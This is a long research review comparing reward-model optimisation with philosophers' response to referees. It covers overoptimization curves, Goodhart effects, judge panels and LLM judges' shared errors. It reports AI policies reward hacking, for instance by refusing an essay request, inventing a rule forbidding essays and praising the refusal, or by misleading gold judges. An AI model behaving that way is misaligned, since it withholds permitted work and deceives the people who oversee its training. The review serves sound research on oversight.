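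In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole process using citations instead of philosophers' ratings. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained judges to pick the paper in each pair with more citations. A small judge improved from 58.1% to 77.3% accuracy. They then used it to train a policy that reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up project. Because a single idea is hard to score in isolation, the judge compared every idea in a group with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. A group of eight requires 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats six of the other seven gets a reward of 6/7.

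To check the result, Tong and colleagues had three other language models vote on whether the trained or the untrained policy had the better idea. The larger trained policy won 81.5% of the time. But when they repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the policy still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the gain over 50% did not depend on the citations. The judge may be good at picking research ideas even without that training, or the policy may have learned to produce ideas that language models rate highly whether or not they are good. Qwen's high scores for bad model-written critiques make the second explanation more plausible. Tong and colleagues note that nobody carried out the proposed projects, so the experiment can't settle which explanation is right.

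### Judging which work is worth doing

Conceptual alignment researchers have to decide which questions to work on, as well as whether an argument succeeds. The closest test of how well people choose questions is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which covers proposals for empirical safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. They then selected 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores, and they estimate that researchers would agree on these 77% of the time.

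The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5, the top scorer on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were both near chance. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong asked whether the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their judgments. They could, but they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

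Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their rubric, the same one the researchers used, told them not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

Models may do better on LMCA because a critique and its target contain most of what a reader needs to judge whether the critique works, whereas the value of an experiment depends on how it would turn out and what else researchers could do with the time. Among other differences between the tests, all the TASTE proposals came from one model, so they may be unusually similar in quality. Still, a policy trained with an LMCA judge could become very good at refuting whatever positions it receives without getting any better at choosing which positions to examine.

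### Using journals' decisions instead

A developer could avoid collecting new ratings by training a judge on decisions that journals have already made. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, did this in eight fields, not including philosophy. They sorted each field's journals into four tiers of prestige and reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing. Then they trained small models on a few thousand pitches per field to predict the tier. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of each field's best model ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

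In management, where the best trained model got 59.2%, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The experts' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, leaving out ties, and eleven leading AI models without the special training averaged 31.1%. The right answer was the tier of the journal that had published the article, so the trained model's higher score does not show that it has better judgment than the editors. The experts also saw only the pitch, without the methods or results that the journal's own referees had seen, and each pitch got about three expert ratings.

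The smallest commercial model in the study also relied heavily on presentation. Its accuracy in management fell from 57.5% to 33.3% when Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to a brief statement of the idea. A larger model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. A policy trained against the smaller model could probably raise its reward by learning to frame ideas the way papers in prestigious journals do, which would be much easier than learning to produce better ideas.

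Journal decisions are easy to collect and reflect many more people's judgments than LMCA does. But Gong and colleagues warn that a model trained on them may inherit journals' biases towards incremental work and dominant approaches. If Dennett and Kitcher are right about philosophy, a judge trained on its journals would learn to reward the kind of puzzle they complain about. Training a policy with that judge would then push it towards the same puzzles philosophers have already drifted towards, and any reward hacking would add to that drift.

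## How much more strongly does training optimise for approval than a career does?

Optimisation strength is how far a process moves work from what its author would otherwise have produced towards whatever scores well. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training optimises AI research for human approval more than human researchers optimise theirs. They expect the remaining mistakes to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. They don't measure the difference, but other researchers have measured how far training moves a policy and how that affects the quality of its work.

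### How far a policy moves

The usual measure is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It compares the probability that the trained policy π gives to an output with the probability that the starting model π₀ gave it:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))], with y drawn from π

The divergence is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the trained policy writes more of what the starting model rarely wrote. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose the starting model wrote half of its objections in confident prose, and the trained policy writes only those, in the same proportions as before. Each confident objection is now twice as likely, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If only one in a hundred of the starting model's objections had been confident, the divergence would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

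A developer can also optimise for a judge's approval without training anything. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n drafts, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. To work out the divergence, let u be the share of all possible drafts that score lower than a given draft. An ordinary draft is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

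KL = ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n drafts. Choosing the best of 20 drafts gives 3.00 − 0.95, or about 2.05 nats. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives only 5.91 nats, because each extra draft is less likely to beat the best one so far.

The formula assumes that no two drafts tie, but real models repeat themselves. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the formula as an upper bound. For example, if a model can write only two different objections and writes them equally often, picking the best of a million drafts shifts its output distribution by at most 0.69 nats.

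### When more optimisation makes the work worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how quality changes as a policy moves further from its starting point. Collecting enough human ratings to check the proxy against would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). The gold model chose the better answer in each of about 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

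The proxy scores kept rising. The gold scores rose, peaked and then fell. Two simple formulas fit the gain in gold score, R, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α describes how much optimisation improves quality, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

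Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its divergence.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, quality peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 drafts. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million drafts. Overshooting the peak slightly therefore reduces quality only a little, but a developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell where the peak was.

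Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, the proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers get long enough. Using a larger proxy or training it on more data reduced the problem.

### What newer experiments changed

Later experiments found the same rise and fall with newer models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a training judge that checked answers against a list of criteria, and had a stronger model grade the answers at regular intervals as the gold standard. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

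Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the same pattern with judges that give a score without reasoning first. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising, but Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that one policy had learned to refuse a request for an essay, invent a rule that forbade essays, and add a note praising the refusal. These responses got high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. A rising gold score is therefore weaker evidence of quality than the 2022 experiment suggests, especially when the gold standard is a language model.

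The gold score doesn't always decline, however. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), where training included the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, it levelled off. Even so, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty for the levelling off, but Liu and colleagues found that a similar penalty did not prevent the decline, so its effect seems to depend on the set-up.

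Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain conditions, quality under best-of-n can only rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as n grows. A judge's errors matter only if they favour some outputs over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds two points to every objection. All its scores are wrong, but it still picks the best objection.

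The amount of data behind the judge also limits how much optimisation is worth doing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the improvement that M comparisons between outputs can support:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among the starting model's outputs, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all outputs relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further can't raise the ceiling.

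Ratings of philosophical arguments are scarce, so this limit could matter a lot. Suppose each of LMCA's 2,140 ratings counts as one comparison. If every rating were relevant to every position, the ceiling would stop rising at 8.4 nats. If each were relevant to only one of the 560 positions, it would stop at 2.2 nats, about what a developer gets by choosing the best of 23 drafts. The true limit is probably higher than 2.2 nats, because the theory assumes that all information about quality comes from the comparisons, and a judge built on a language model already has some information about arguments. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula only on best-of-n and a method of reweighting sampled answers, using preferences from a large reward model, so it may not hold for reinforcement learning on philosophers' ratings.

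### Counting the judgments

If a philosopher makes three submissions a year and gets two reports on each, she will receive 210 reports in 35 years. If a training run has 1,000 steps, with 512 outputs scored at each step, the policy will receive 512,000 scores. In this illustration, the policy gets about 2,400 times as many judgments as the philosopher.

Real training runs are of a similar size. Wang and colleagues' runs had 600 steps of 512 outputs, or about 307,000 scores. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, or at least 1.2 million scores. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the AI company DeepSeek trained one model for 10,400 steps of 512 outputs, but the outputs were mostly answers to problems in areas like mathematics and coding, and simple rules checked them. For a related model, the company used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of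 the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer might lead to reward hacking.

The count leaves out informal comments from friends, supervisors and seminar audiences, but fifty of these per submission would add only 5,250 judgments over the career, about 1% of the policy's total. It also leaves out the referee responses that philosophers imagine as they write, which may lead them to reject dozens of sentences. Imagining these responses is a bit like consulting a private reward model, but one based on only a few hundred real reports.

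A philosopher may also learn from a report which premise failed and why, and may abandon a whole project after reading it. A single score of 0.3 contains no explanation and changes the policy's parameters only slightly. The ratio of 2,400 compares only the numbers of judgments, and the ratio of their effects could be far smaller.

### A whole profession's feedback

Critics of philosophy complain about the field as a whole, which gets far more feedback than any one philosopher. If 10,000 philosophers each receive six reports a year, the field receives 60,000 a year, or 3 million in 50 years, almost six times as many judgments as in the illustrative training run. On this view, philosophy has already been through something as intense as a training run, and the drift that Dennett and Kitcher describe is the result.

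Referee reports, unlike a judge's scores in training, don't update one shared set of parameters. When a judge scores 512 critiques, the training algorithm combines the scores into a single change to one policy. If confidence raised the scores of the policy's critiques of utilitarianism, the policy may write more confidently about free will at the next step. When a referee complains about a paper on free will, hardly anyone but the author and the editors ever sees the complaint. Ten thousand philosophers who have each received 210 reports have therefore mostly learned separate, though overlapping, sets of lessons.

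But the reply goes too far if it means that the profession doesn't pool its feedback at all. Teaching, imitation and hiring all spread what referees reward. In the earlier example of inheritance, writers of short replies grew from 10% to 64% of the field. For that one habit, the KL divergence is

0.64·ln(0.64/0.10) + 0.36·ln(0.36/0.90) ≈ 0.86 nats

This is slightly more than choosing the best of five drafts gives, and it took about sixty years. The example is invented, and a field that also changed in other ways would have moved further.

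A single hiring decision overstates how strongly hiring selects across the profession, because the same people apply for many jobs. If a committee picks the best of 200 applicants purely on their record of pleasing referees, the divergence from the applicant pool is 4.3 nats. But if 40 of the 200 eventually get a job, the profession has kept its top fifth, and the divergence is at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats. It will be lower if committees care about anything besides publications, or if publications are partly luck. Hiring also changes who writes philosophy, and the people hired may go on writing much as they did before.

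The reply therefore holds only in a weaker form. Philosophers do share what they learn from referees, but the sharing takes years and loses most of the detail. When philosophers retire, the profession also loses what they learned about referees, except for what their students picked up. A policy keeps its parameters, and a developer can run thousands of copies of it, each with everything it learned from all 512,000 scores. The objection is still right that counting only one philosopher's reports overstates the gap, because some of what that philosopher knows about referees came from other people's papers.

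### What delay does

Liu and colleagues' longest training runs took about 120 hours, at six minutes per step. Philosophers wait over three months on average for a journal's first decision, enough time for about twenty such runs.

Someone who wants to exploit a judge's habits has to find out what they are, and slow feedback makes this hard. Suppose confident prose raises a paper's chance of acceptance from 20% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference from verdicts alone, at the usual 5% significance level, a philosopher would have to submit about 1,100 confident papers and 1,100 cautious ones. At three submissions a year, this would take over 700 years. A model in training produces 2,200 outputs in little more than four steps of 512 outputs each, which would take less than half an hour at six minutes per step. A weak preference that no author could detect can still shift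 the training algorithm's averages, even though the algorithm doesn't run a statistical test. A philosopher would learn faster if referees wrote that they liked the confident tone, but referees may not notice that it influenced them.

Slow review also limits honest learning, since an author who has become better at finding deep objections waits just as long to find out whether referees value them. But philosophers can learn a lot about whether an argument works without referees, by rereading it or showing it to a colleague the same day. They have fewer ways to learn what referees will wrongly approve of, so slow review probably limits gaming more than honest learning. A policy that learns only from a judge's score learns both to argue better and to exploit the judge from the same feedback, which arrives equally fast for both.

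The policies that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge needed many rounds of feedback. Their gold scores rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply, probably because the policies had found a strategy like the invented rule. At six minutes a step, 700 steps take about three days, whereas 700 consecutive journal verdicts would take about 188 years at the average wait. A referee would notice a paper that praised itself, and philosophers have very few chances to stumble on a subtler strategy.

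A slow process also gives other people time to object. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists have often judged badly, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an "aether", but that science progressed anyway because later work corrected such errors. A philosopher may read several replies to one paper before finishing the next, whereas a five-day training run can end before any philosopher has read an output.

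### Why careers don't fit on the KL scale

We can't measure a philosopher's career in nats and look up the result on Gao and colleagues' curves, because calculating KL divergence requires the probability of each output before and after optimisation. A language model computes these probabilities as it writes, but nobody can say how likely a philosopher was to write a particular paper. The calculation for reply-writers was possible only because the example specified the proportions of a single habit.

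It also isn't clear what baseline to use for a career. It could be the philosopher's writing before graduate school, or what they would have written without referees. Philosophers also change their work because they read new books or change their minds, and KL divergence includes every change, whatever caused it. Someone who gave up metaphysics for ethics after a bereavement might have moved far from the baseline without optimising for approval at all.

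Even for a single language model, KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n to achieve similar results, and they warn against using it to compare how much the two methods optimise. Some changes increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can have a large effect. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that accuracy in one legal reasoning experiment fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the logged divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. The test had only 84 questions, and training software often logs an average per token (a word or piece of a word), in which case the divergence over a whole answer would be many times larger. Still, low divergence is not enough to show that a policy is safe to use.

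Gao and colleagues got more comparable results for the two methods when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. That approach doesn't work well for careers, because journals have room for only so many papers. If every philosopher became better at pleasing referees, the acceptance rate would hardly change, even though the whole field might have shifted toward what referees like.

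Training very likely optimises for approval more strongly than a career does, because it gives one policy many more judgments than a philosopher gets, delivers them much faster, and uses them all to change the same parameters. But it doesn't follow that the risk is 2,400 times as large, or any other multiple. On the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, moving further from the starting point improves the work up to a peak and then makes it worse, and the position of the peak depends on the judge. With a good enough judge, a policy could move much further than any philosopher does and still write better philosophy as a result.

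## Does it matter that referees disagree while a reward model stays fixed?

A paper that suits one referee's tastes will usually go to a different referee at the next journal, while a policy may face the same judge half a million times. To see how much this matters, it helps to split a judge's score into three parts:

score = quality + shared bias + idiosyncratic error

A shared bias is an error that most or all judges make in the same direction, such as rating confident prose too highly. An idiosyncratic error is peculiar to one judge, such as marking a paper down for ignoring a particular book. Idiosyncratic errors change from referee to referee, but a fixed reward model repeats the same ones, so whatever wrongly raised a score once will raise it again.

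### A worked example

Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. Quality has a variance of 1 and shared bias a variance of 0.25. Idiosyncratic error has a variance of 2.75 for referees and 0.5 for the fixed judge. These numbers are made up, but the ones for referees are fairly realistic. Two referees' scores have only quality and shared bias in common, so they correlate at (1 + 0.25)/4, or 0.31, close to the 0.36 between reviewers at ICLR.

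Now suppose an author writes 20 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and each part of the score contributes in proportion to its variance:

gain in quality = 1.87 × variance of quality / standard deviation of score

Referees' scores have a variance of 4 (standard deviation 2), so the gain in quality is 0.93. The fixed judge's scores have a variance of 1.75 (standard deviation 1.32), so the gain is 1.41. Replacing the variance of quality with the variance of another part gives the rest of the table.

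| Average for the winning draft | A different referee for each draft | One fixed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| Shared bias | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Idiosyncratic error | 2.57 | 0.71 |
| Error that recurs at the next reading | 0.23 | 1.06 |

The fixed judge picks better drafts because its total error is smaller. But all of its error repeats, so it will give its winner the same undeserved 1.06 every time. When another referee reads the draft that won under the referees, the 2.57 disappears on average and only 0.23 of undeserved credit remains, so the fixed judge leaves more to exploit.

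The protection comes from changing the referees, not just from having several. Averaging the reports of five or six referees would reduce the noise to about 0.5, making the average as accurate as the fixed judge. The repeatable error would be about 0.35 if new referees read each draft, but it would return to about 1.06 if the same ones read every draft, because their averaged quirks would be as permanent as the judge's.

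### Which errors a policy can learn

The table counts an error as repeatable if it recurs when the judge rereads the same draft. A policy has to write new critiques of new positions, so it can use only the errors that carry over from one critique to another. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which errors carry over. In 814 training runs, they taught small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

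One of their artificial judges accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After the policy was trained against this judge, the judge accepted 83 to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorised which wrong answers would be accepted. On new questions, the judge accepted 35 to 36% of the policy's wrong answers, about the rate expected by chance.

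A judge's errors about a whole kind of question carried over very well to new questions. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that one policy already answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the policy said "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions about former-state capitals whose answers it had known. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. Errors about the form of an answer also carried over. In all eight runs with a judge that rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions.

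So if a judge happens to overrate one critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia, the policy learns almost nothing from it about how to criticise a theory of free will. But the policy can learn something it can use repeatedly from a judge that overrates every appeal to infinite cases, or every critique with numbered points. If a fifth of the fixed judge's error is of this general kind, the error that carries over falls from 1.06 to 0.49, which is still about twice the referees' 0.23. The policy learned a bad rule about former states from a dozen verdicts, and few philosophers ever get that many reports from the same referee.

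The judges' knowledge of individual answers didn't carry over much either, since judges that knew the correct answers improved only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. A policy might therefore gain less from a fixed judge's accuracy than the table implies. But training on philosophy would probably carry over more of what the judge gets right, and perhaps more of what it gets wrong. Someone who learns to spot a question-begging premise can spot one in many arguments, while knowing the capital of Yugoslavia doesn't help with the capital of the Ottoman Empire.

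### When higher scores mean worse work

In the worked example, more optimisation always improves the expected quality of the work, because a draft that the fixed judge scores at s has an expected quality of s/1.75. Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts gains 2.45 in quality instead of 1.41. With a perfect judge, the gain would have been 3.24, so the fixed judge's errors only slow progress.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional Goodhart effect. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, which they consider unavoidable. This effect can't fully explain Gao and colleagues' curves, though, because quality eventually fell.

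Quality can fall if it trades off against something the judge overrates. Let x measure how many qualifications a policy deletes from an objection. Deleting a few makes the objection clearer, but deleting too many makes it false, so suppose its quality is 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1. The judge adds a bonus of x to the quality for sounding confident, so the score is 3x − x², which peaks at x = 1.5. From x = 1 to x = 1.5, the score rises from 2 to 2.25 while the quality falls from 1 to 0.75. With a bonus of 2x, the score would peak at x = 2, where the quality is 0, the same as before any deletions.

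Manheim and Garrabrant call it an extremal effect when a proxy works in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. In a causal effect, someone changes the proxy directly without changing what made it informative. For example, if philosophers write confidently because they have checked their arguments, confidence is a sign of quality in existing papers, but training a policy to sound confident breaks that connection. In their remaining type, the adversarial effect, an agent with different goals exploits the proxy. They mention the story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An author who pads a paper with citations to please likely referees is doing something similar. A policy can produce extremal and causal effects whether or not it has goals.

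The trade-off also shows the effect of disagreement among referees more directly. Suppose half of all referees add a bonus of 1.5x for confidence and the other half subtract 0.5x. An author who can't predict which kind will read the paper does best to write for the average, a bonus of 0.5x. This gives x = 1.25 and a quality of 0.94, a loss of 0.06. If one of these referees becomes a fixed judge, the policy learns that referee's taste. Quality is then 0.94 if the judge penalizes confidence and 0.44 if the judge rewards it. The average loss over the two kinds of judge is 0.31, five times the author's loss.

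### Rare, enormous errors

Quality can also fall without any trade-off if a judge occasionally makes an enormous mistake. Suppose one objection in 10,000 contains a phrase that happens to get an absurdly high score. Someone who picks the best of 20 objections will almost never come across it, but someone who picks the best of 50,000 will come across it 99% of the time and end up with an objection of average quality. The gain from choosing among more objections therefore grows at first and then disappears.

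*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model, even if it is penalised for moving away from that model. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that whether further optimisation is useless or harmful depends on the tails.

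Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some from a language model, and searched for texts with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They concluded that the decline Gao and colleagues observed probably comes from errors that depend on quality, as in the example with deleted qualifications.

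Capping a judge's scores at 9 limits the size of its errors, but the judge can still give a 9 to a bad objection. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained against judges without reasoning eventually reached that maximum. At that point, the judge's scores no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones that also get a 9.

Even if a judge's errors average out at every level of quality, stricter selection can lower the average quality of the work selected. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a variance of 1. The judge makes random errors, with a variance of 4, on work within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all other work perfectly. Work that scores above 2 then has an average quality of about 0.57, but work that scores above 4 averages only about 0.32, because nearly all of it is middling work that the judge overrated. Philosophy journals may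 have a mild version of this problem, if Rupert is right that editors agree about which papers are hopeless while referees of the remaining papers often disagree.

### Judges that reason before they score

Accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how a judge performs in training. Liu and colleagues showed this by comparing judges with and without reasoning. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, which scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some learned to give the score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the OpenAI model's written reasoning and then practised predicting its scores.

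On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, a judge with 14 billion parameters and no reasoning scored 87.8, while a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9. This test favored the larger judge, but policies trained against it ended up with poor gold scores, while a policy trained against the smaller one earned very high gold scores. Giving the larger judge criteria that the gold judge had written for each request raised its agreement to 89.7, but training against it still led to poor gold scores.

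Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained the 4-billion-parameter judge only by rewarding correct predictions, its agreement was 85.1, almost as high as before. But policies trained against it got high scores from it and low ones from the gold judge. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before each score did lead to better gold scores than judges that wrote about 40.

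The highest gold scores went to outputs that misled the gold judge. One possible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning also learns its mistakes, so a policy that exploits those mistakes raises both scores. A judge trained without that reasoning makes more mistakes of its own, and the gold scores can reveal when a policy exploits them. If this explanation is right, the imitation stage made the reward hacking harder to detect without necessarily reducing it.

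The deception also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On a public benchmark of creative writing, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 preferred the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter policy to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge come from the same company, so it isn't very surprising that they make some of the same mistakes. The deception still worked on the gold judge when its instructions were rewritten to include a warning about it.

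A judge can also be accurate for the wrong reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons 19 models gave for preferring one answer to another with the reasons people gave. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched people's only about half as well. In one case, a user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100. o3-mini gave one answer credit for a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters, whereas o3 checked the lengths. Both picked the answer people preferred, but a policy trained against o3-mini could learn to add the heading and ignore the limit.

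### Panels of reward models

Developers can copy a journal's use of several referees by combining several reward models. In the worked example, averaging five fixed judges whose idiosyncratic errors are independent cuts the variance of that error from 0.5 to 0.1. The best of 20 drafts then gains 1.61 in quality, more than with one fixed judge, and its repeatable error falls from 1.06 to 0.56. Even with unlimited judges, the repeatable error would be 0.42, because averaging doesn't reduce shared bias.

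Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data but with different random seeds. To imitate disagreement among human raters, they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. They combined the scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and taking the average minus a penalty that grew as the scores diverged.

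| Method | Best of up to 12,500 answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Gold score eventually fell when labels were noisy | Less cautious than the other two, and more prone to decline |
| Lowest score | No decline | No decline if combined with a small KL penalty |
| Average minus a disagreement penalty | No decline | No decline if combined with a small KL penalty |

A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and the larger penalty made the policy noticeably worse. Taking the lowest score is similar to how many philosophy journals reject a paper after one negative report, and it may have a similar drawback. A bold critique that four judges rate highly and one mistakenly rates low would get the low score.

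Random mislabelling is also easy for an ensemble to handle, because it doesn't favour any particular style of answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. These reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time.

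Variety among the reward models helped. In one test, a larger reward model compared the best summaries chosen by each method with those of the starting policy. A single reward model's choices won 85.3% of the time, an ensemble that shared its pretraining won 87.3%, and an ensemble with separate pretraining won 90%. But reinforcement learning still led the policy to exploit errors that every member shared. About 8% of the answers in one set of training data were lists, and human raters had chosen lists no more often than they had rejected them. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In another task, the summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues think training can push a policy towards unusual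 outputs that all the reward models misjudge in the same way.

Using models from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel of J judges is worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The fixed judges in the worked example have a total error variance of 0.75, of which 0.25 is shared, so ρ is one third. Nine of them are equivalent to 2.45 independent judges, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the effective size of real panels of language models levelled off at a very similar figure, between 2.3 and 3.1, and that adding judges beyond five made almost no difference.

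The same limit appears when researchers train against a panel. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy solved school mathematics problems and several models evaluated the solutions. The policy's accuracy, checked against known answers, rose at first and then fell, while the panel's reward kept rising. Yue and Vance also replaced their strict judge with a majority vote of five judges. The majority rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states, and the trained policies refused to give at least 85% of the former-state capitals they had known.

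A developer could instead pick a judge at random from the panel for each critique, to imitate an author's uncertainty about who will referee a paper. But over half a million critiques, training would still respond to the panel's average preferences. The model could learn the judges' shared errors just as easily, even though each score would be harder to predict.

### Errors that most judges share

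Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, found that models from several companies err in the same direction, by approving unsound research proposals. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether the proposed experiments were sound. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the proposals that the conference's reviewers had rated as unsound. The reviewers had read the full papers, so Ho and colleagues also had researchers judge 327 proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound.

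Generosity alone would do little harm in training, because it wouldn't change how a judge ranks the outputs. The bigger problem is that the models barely distinguished sound proposals from unsound ones. They approved 91.8% of the sound ones, only 18 points more than the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, approvals fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals and 36.2% for sound ones. That gap is 16 points, so the models had become stricter but no better at telling the two apart. Stronger models have since overtaken the newest ones in the test, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and may do better. But nine of the twelve models tested approved more than 70% of the unsound proposals, so a majority vote among the twelve would probably have approved most of those too.

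Philosophy's referees aren't independent either, which is a serious objection to the idea that their disagreement protects the field. Referees from the same tradition share biases despite their individual quirks. They may all prefer narrow, well-defended claims, for example. Katzav and Vaesen's history of *Mind* suggests that such a bias can last for decades. The drift that Dennett and Kitcher describe looks more like the effect of a shared bias than of any one referee's quirks.

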